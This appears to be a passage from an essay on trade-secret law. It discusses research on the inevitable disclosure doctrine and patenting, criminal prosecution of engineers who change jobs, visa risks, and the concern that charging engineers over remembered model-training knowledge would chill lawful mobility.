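Hsu (2018), in *Trade Secrets*, examined states whose courts had adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which can keep an engineer from joining a competitor. Inventors there had worse patenting results than inventors elsewhere, and Hsu interpreted this as harm to innovation. The study did not show that reduced mobility was the cause. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation here, because a company with stronger protection for its secrets has less reason to patent. In an earlier study, Png linked stronger trade-secret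 laws to more research spending at large and high-tech companies, but to less patenting in some industries.

Both studies concern civil law, and California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine. There seems to be no comparable study of criminal enforcement. Prison is a more frightening threat than a lawsuit, but with only about a dozen cases a year, very few people who change jobs are prosecuted.

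The effect on immigration could be larger. An engineer on a work visa who loses a job during an investigation usually has about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, even if prosecutors never file charges. Fear was already widespread among scientists of Chinese descent under the China Initiative.

How much prosecutions discourage engineers from lawfully changing jobs probably depends on what prosecutors charge. An honest engineer can avoid any risk from a case like Zhang's by not taking schematics. Criminal cases over what engineers remember about training a model would frighten far more people who had done nothing wrong, because they can't change jobs without taking that knowledge with them.
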